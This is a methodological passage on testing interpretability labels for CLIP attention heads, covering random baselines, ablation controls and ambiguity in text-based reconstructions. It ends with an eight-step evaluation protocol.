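Coherence ratings are less directly tied to the model's behaviour. The judge sees only the words, so five words for red would get the top rating even if the direction encoded shape. COMP also favours words that resemble those it has already picked, which adds some coherence to every list. One control would be to run COMP on random directions and rate those lists too. Some of them would probably look quite coherent, because COMP has 1.35 million entries to choose from.

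To compute its association score, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* checks most labels against the same texts that ChatGPT used to write them, so some agreement is inevitable. A researcher could instead write each label from the first five texts and check it against the next five. Lists of five texts, each from a different head, would show how often a label fits by chance.

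### Removal tests and random baselines

Some tests that remove part of a decomposition and observe the result cannot fail, even though removal seems more direct than asking for ratings. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* writes each class score as a sum of concept scores, subtracts the largest ones and reports the average drop. If the concept scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the largest lowers the total by 0.5, whether or not CLIP relies on that concept. Comparing with random removals would not help, because removing the largest numbers always lowers a sum the most. The test needs a quantity that the explanation does not define, such as CLIP's own score after someone edits the concept out of the image.

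Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether because setting a concept to zero may not remove it and may disturb other concepts. They also object that the altered vector may be unlike anything the network normally processes, so the network's response may have little to do with the concept.

Their objections are weaker for CLIP's direct effects. Mean ablation avoids setting anything to zero, and when it changes only the final sum, no later layer has to process the result. The objections apply fully to ablation inside the running network, where self-repair can also hide a part's importance. There it helps to compare against removing random parts from the same layer, since that disturbs the network too. Removing the random parts should change the vector by about as much as removing the part being tested.

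Work on sparse autoencoders shows why the random baseline matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The paper then used real activations to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values.

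| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The random versions did almost as well on the first two tests and slightly better on causal editing, which seems the most direct evidence. A good score for interpretability or editing therefore proves little without a random version's score on the same test for comparison. The results do not show that CLIP's head labels are arbitrary, because TextSpan and SITH take their directions from the model's own outputs or weights. In the study by Rocchi and colleagues, trained autoencoders clearly beat random ones at predicting labelled concepts, so the choice of test matters too.

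A random control can also be too easy to beat. In 2025, Yamauchi and colleagues compared TEXTER, their method for explaining a classifier's prediction in words, with three texts drawn at random from the same pool. TEXTER did better on 100 photographs, with every model and measure. But the measures scored how well the texts fitted pictures that TEXTER had generated, which gives TEXTER an advantage over any method that did not use those pictures.

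### Different labels can fit equally well

Reconstruction scores cannot identify one correct set of labels, because any two sets of texts that span the same directions rebuild a head equally well. For example, any 64 independent texts would rebuild a ViT-L/14 head almost perfectly, regardless of their meaning.

This explains why the general and class-specific pools of Gandelsman and colleagues gave similar accuracy at 60 texts per head. The two pools contain different sentences, and their accuracy is no reason to prefer either. SpLiCE has the same ambiguity. Its MSCOCO and LAION vocabularies scored nearly the same, even though a word found in only one vocabulary can appear only in the lists made from that vocabulary.

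If one pool gives "scarlet" and another gives "crimson", the disagreement is harmless because a reader learns the same thing, but it is a problem if one gives "steel" and the other "drink". Counting identical words would treat both cases as failures, so it is better to compare the embeddings of the lists. Basile and colleagues did this, but their score ignores sign, so a researcher should also check that the lists are more similar than average rather than less.

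Agreement across pools or between reruns is evidence for the broad theme, but not for the exact words. Comparing reruns supports "letters" for L22H8 but gives a researcher reason to leave L20H8 unnamed.

### An evaluation protocol

The following steps test the label of a single head. With small changes they also suit neurons, SITH directions and word lists for pictures.

1. Write down the label, the property it names, the tasks that should depend on it and all cutoffs. Keep one set of pictures for finding the label and another for testing it. If the label or a cutoff changes after the test, the result does not count.
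2. Check that all contributions add up to the model's embedding. Anything beyond a rounding error means there is a mistake in the code.
3. Rebuild the head's output on the test pictures from 5, 10 and 20 texts. Do the same with random vectors projected into the head's space, texts phrased in the same style, and the list of another head in the same layer, giving each control the same chance to choose from its pool. Report explained variance, cosine similarity after centring, and the error in class probabilities. The list fails if it does no better than these controls.
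4. Train a classifier for the named property on the part of the head's output that the texts leave out. If it does better than a classifier trained on shuffled labels, the description is incomplete, though the label may still be right.
5. Show people the pictures with the highest output along the label's direction, together with the label and four others, without saying which is correct. The label fails if they choose it no more often than chance, or if a wrong label from the same layer does as well.
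6. Repeat the labelling with a second text pool, a second image set in which the property varies, and a new random sample. The label fails if its theme disappears.
7. Edit the property in or out of test pictures and make control edits of the same size elsewhere. The head's output should move along the label's direction, and in the expected sense. The label fails if the control edits move it as far.
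8. Ablate the head and compare the result with ablating other heads from the same layer whose outputs vary about as much. Measure both the tasks that need the property and tasks that do not. If the head's removal has no selective effect, the researcher cannot claim that CLIP depends on this head for the property. The label itself may survive, because other heads may supply the same information.

Researchers who test more heads need more random controls for each one. A meaningless label has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random controls, so if the labels on 64 late heads were all meaningless, about three would pass by chance. With 999 controls per head, the expected number falls to 0.06.
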